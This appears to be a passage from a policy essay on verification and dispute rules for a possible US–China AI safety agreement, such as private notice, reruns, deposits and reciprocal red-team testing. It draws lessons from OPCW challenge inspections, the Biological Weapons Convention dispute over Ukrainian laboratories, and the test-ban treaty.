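Nobody has ever applied either penalty. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. Robert Mathews notes in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

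### Do penalties silence true accusers?

A penalty can also deter honest accusers, because checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a state finds a real and dangerous flaw in a rival's AI model. Most of the benefit of a warning goes to other countries, so the state gains only 2 units if it is believed. There is a 20% chance that a faulty check will "refute" its true report and it will gain nothing, so its expected gain is 1.6. A penalty of 14 brings an expected loss of 2.8, so the state does better to keep quiet. If the penalty is 5.2, the expected loss is only about 1, and the state does better to report the flaw.

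Checking claims well is therefore safer than imposing a large penalty, because a smaller penalty can then deter liars and fewer true claims should be wrongly refuted. If a check refuted true claims as often as false ones, any penalty large enough to deter liars would also discourage honest accusers who have as much to gain.

The chemical convention's record doesn't show whether its penalty deterred any accusations. The possible bill is small, and Asada's analysis suggests that the council would rarely block a request. Members seem more likely to have held back because an accuser must hand over all appropriate information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies or satellites. They may also have held back because they found other ways to get help, such as the special missions the OPCW lists over the past decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

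An accuser can also avoid the abuse clauses, which apply to inspection requests, by making the same charge at a press conference. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Britain relied on Ukraine's investigation and asked other members to support an independent OPCW inquiry into who was responsible. Britain may well be right, but a government with weak evidence could make an equally public accusation. An AI agreement would have to cover official public claims as well as formal complaints. Even then, a government could leak a finding to a newspaper and deny that it was official.

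### Who inspects whom

An agreement between two states has no uninvolved members to decide whether an accusation is abusive. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who carries out inspections under past treaties, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

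Under bilateral treaties, the two sides inspected each other 95% of the time. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral organisation are harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible, but the figures show who does the inspecting, not whose reports people believed. They do suggest that a US–China agreement would probably rely on rival testers unless the two governments chose to break with precedent. The governments could still have the rival's experts search for failures and let an outside panel with less at stake decide whether a report was false.

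Such a panel would need skilled staff and reliable funding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A state that dislikes the panel's work could also stop funding it. The Straits Times reported that the OPCW was short a quarter of its budget in November 2026. The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, and the unpaid part equals about two-thirds of the shortfall. Greg Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the shortage would prevent new investigations. If a panel can't afford to rerun tests, false accusations are less likely to be refuted, however good its rules are.

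Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that challenge inspections tend not to happen when the violator has a powerful patron. They suggest unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Inspectors can detect a large training run from computing records, but not whether a model gives out nerve-agent recipes. The closest equivalent for red-teaming would be to rerun every serious finding automatically.

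### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has neither inspectors nor penalties for abusive accusations. Its members can only consult each other or complain to the United Nations Security Council. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the treaty, an example of the accusations such rules can allow.

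The United States funded work in Ukrainian laboratories. Lederer (2022) describes it as part of a programme to reduce the risk of deadly outbreaks, which grew out of efforts in the 1990s to dismantle the Soviet Union's weapons programmes. Shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed at three Security Council meetings between March and May 2022 that the laboratories were doing military work. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

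According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, the formal procedure began in June, when Russia sent Washington a note with what it called questions. The United States answered ten days later and objected that the note contained only assertions. Russia found the answer inadequate and requested a consultative meeting of the convention's members. The only earlier meeting of this kind was in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops.

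The members met privately in Geneva in September. Russia raised four matters: an American patent, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone equipped to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the American funding. Each concerned something that could have a peaceful use. Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those eligible. Only Russia alleged a violation. Eight others, including China, said that the United States and Ukraine had questions to answer or supported Russia's use of the procedure, while 42 rejected the charge.

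The meeting still ended without a conclusion, because its final report required consensus, which the accuser could block. Lederer reports that the members recorded only that they couldn't agree.

In October Russia complained to the Security Council under a part of the convention that nobody had used before. Its 310-page dossier repeated what it had presented in Geneva. Russia proposed that the council's fifteen members form a commission and report by 30 November. Both Russia and the United States, one of the accused, would therefore have helped to judge the accusation.

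The council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it. The other ten members abstained, leaving the proposal seven votes short of the nine it needed. Lentzos concludes that 13 states thought the allegations lacked evidence, but the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records more varied reasons. Ireland, Albania and Norway said that Russia had offered no credible evidence. India wanted the countries concerned to consult each other. The United Arab Emirates objected that the council had not agreed on how to use the new procedure. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case first, though according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), it and Kenya had earlier signalled that they were open to an investigation.

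Russia lost the vote and was almost alone, but it faced no formal penalty. It kept its veto and its right to make the same complaint again. After the vote, its representative said Russia still had questions for the two countries. Lentzos judges that the campaign failed to persuade other states, so *G* was probably smaller than Moscow had hoped, but *P* was close to zero.

The charge was very probably false, but no neutral inspector ever refuted it on site. A UN official told the council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. The vote therefore let Russia also argue that Western countries had blocked an inquiry. China similarly said that nobody should block Russia's complaint.

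A "red light" procedure, under which independent inspectors go in unless enough members vote to stop them, might have served the accused better. Only three of the fifteen members voted against Russia's proposal, far too few to stop an inspection under a rule like the chemical convention's. Inspectors might have struggled to work in a country at war, but if they had found nothing, Russia would have had a harder time repeating the charge.

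The accusation may also have served as an excuse. In March 2022, NATO and the G7 warned that Russia might use such charges as a pretext for using chemical or biological weapons itself. The convention did not require an accuser to wait for a verdict before acting on its accusation.

### Private notice and a deadline for the reply

Suppose an AI agreement requires the tester to show its finding to the host privately 30 days before publishing it. This weakens the propaganda motive because the host's answer can appear in the first news stories. If the rule reduces *r*, the gain that survives refutation, from 4 to 1, the penalty needed at a 90% chance of refutation falls from 5.1 to 2.1.

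However, private notice could make bargaining easier. During the 30-day notice period, the tester's government can offer to drop the report in return for lower tariffs. To prevent this, the tester should send the report to a third party on the day it gives notice, and neither side should be able to withdraw it quietly.

The host can misuse the 30 days to repair a closed model and then announce that the attack doesn't work. If the host had already committed to the exact model, as technical proof requires, the third party could test the original version. The host might also ask a court to block publication or claim that the report contains secrets. The test-ban treaty offers a partial solution. It gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft report and requires the organisation to attach those comments to the final version. The state may ask to keep unrelated information private,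 but it may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. Under a similar rule, the host of an AI test could remove the text of a working attack from the report, but not the model's failure rate.

The tester also needs a way to shorten the notice period if people are in immediate danger. A third party should have to approve this, since a tester seeking publicity could otherwise call any finding urgent.

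A fixed deadline for the host's reply makes it harder to keep an accusation open as leverage or an excuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state must answer a request for clarification within ten days. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows 48 hours, or 72 if a state has requested an inspection. An AI developer may reasonably need two weeks.

The accuser needs a deadline too, or it can leave a charge open indefinitely, as China's internet regulator has apparently done with Nvidia. An agreement could require the accuser to accept the host's answer or explain its objections within another two weeks. If the two still disagree, the dispute should go to the third party.

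A host could abuse this rule by sending thousands of irrelevant pages on the last day, or by answering one question at a time and requesting an extension after each. In June 2022, Russia and the United States disagreed about whether Russia's note contained questions. The agreement should therefore specify what a reply must include, such as the host's logs of the disputed exchange and the result of a rerun. If the host misses the deadline, the report should come out anyway and state that the host did not answer.

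### Publishing every attempt

If testers must publish the results of every attempt, they can't present their worst transcripts as typical. This weakens the motive to exaggerate for propaganda. If the host also logs every attempt, it is harder for testers to conceal a working attack and save it for espionage.

The host can use the same data to make a real failure look trivial. Suppose the tester made 1,000 attempts to get help with weapons, and 30 succeeded, a rate of 3%. The host could combine these with 99,000 ordinary requests and announce that its model failed only 0.03% of the time. To prevent this, both sides should agree before the test on which requests will count, and they should report results for each type of request separately.

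The host can also learn from a complete log which wordings worked. It can then block only those wordings, leave the underlying flaw in place and claim to have repaired the model. The third party should check a repair with new requests that the host hasn't seen.

Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish. For those, the public could see the number of attempts and successes, while the third party receives the full text. But the host shouldn't decide alone which transcripts are dangerous, or it could withhold the most embarrassing ones by calling them dangerous.

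### Testing both countries' models

Reciprocal testing makes some kinds of exaggeration less useful. Suppose State A's testers use a grader so strict that State B's model, which actually fails 10% of the time, appears to fail 30% of the time. If B's testers can use the same grader on a similar model from A, that model will also appear to fail about 30% of the time, so A will have little basis for claiming that its model is better.

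This is much less effective against fabrication, because someone can forge a failure without using a grader. It is also less effective against a government that wants an excuse to end the agreement. In the missile-treaty dispute, Russia benefited from making both sides look guilty, and A might likewise welcome a bad result for its own model if that helped end the agreement.

The host can bury a true finding by threatening to retaliate. B might tell A that if A publishes a serious flaw in B's model, B will publish one in A's. If both stay silent, the public will see clean reports on two dangerous models. Such a deal would be much harder to make if every finding went to the third party before either government could negotiate over it.

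Losing reciprocal access would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese testers can't download most of the leading American models. The threat of losing it would give China more reason to withhold a true finding about a closed American model, at least while its testers still wanted access.

### A deposit that fabricators lose

Each government could deposit money with a third party and lose it if its testers fabricate a finding. This raises *P* directly and discourages fabrication whether the motive is propaganda, leverage or an excuse. Unlike a fine, a deposit doesn't depend on the guilty government agreeing to pay later.

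A deposit would have to be enormous to deter a false claim worth billions of dollars. A smaller deposit could help if a tester that made a false claim also lost its right to test for a year, as under the test-ban treaty. That loss would hurt a government that depends on testing to learn about its rival's models, but it would hardly matter to one about to leave the agreement.

Revoking testers' access as a penalty would also give the host a strong incentive to accuse honest testers. A company that wanted to get rid of the team most likely to find its flaws would need the panel to declare only one finding a forgery. If the panel wrongly condemns 2% of honest findings and a team submits 50 a year, the team has about a 64% chance of at least one wrongful penalty each year. The team might respond by reporting only its most obvious findings.

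A tester should never forfeit a deposit just because a rerun failed. The panel should require positive evidence of fabrication, such as an altered log or a reply that the recorded model could not have produced. It should also give the tester a chance to respond, and exclude anyone employed by either government from the decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful precedent, since it excludes both accuser and accused from the vote.

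A tester should not lose its deposit for exaggerating, because experts can honestly disagree about whether a vague recipe is dangerous. Some governments would then exaggerate failures instead of fabricating them, but that would still be an improvement because an exaggerated finding contains a real failure that the host can repair.

### No suspension before replication

An agreement could bar a state from suspending its obligations because of a finding that nobody else has replicated. This would weaken the excuse motive by reducing *G*, the gain from a false claim. Suppose *G* is 10 and half of it comes from the chance to resume forbidden training. If the chance of refutation is 50%, removing that half lowers the penalty needed to deter a false claim from 14 to 9.

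The host could abuse the rule by preventing replication. State B could refuse access to its closed model, offer a more cautious version or keep postponing the rerun. State A would then have to keep its obligations while B continued to break its own. Under the chemical convention, if the inspected state refuses to admit the accuser's observer, the final report only records the refusal. An AI agreement would need a stronger response. If B refuses an agreed rerun, the panel could let A suspend its obligations as if the finding had been replicated, without declaring the finding true.

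That gives A an incentive to demand a rerun that B can't accept, such as one that requires B to send its weights to A's capital. The two states would have to agree on the place, the equipment and the maximum number of attempts before any dispute arose. They should also make reruns hard to block, because a rerun in a guarded facility does the host little harm if the accusation is false. Suspensions should be hard to approve, because a wrongful one could restart the work that the agreement was meant to prevent.

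The rule also depends on how easily a state can withdraw from the treaty. If a rerun takes a month but a state can withdraw on two weeks' notice, an accuser that wants to resume forbidden training will withdraw. With six months' notice, as in the INF Treaty, other countries would know the result of the rerun long before the accuser was free to resume training.
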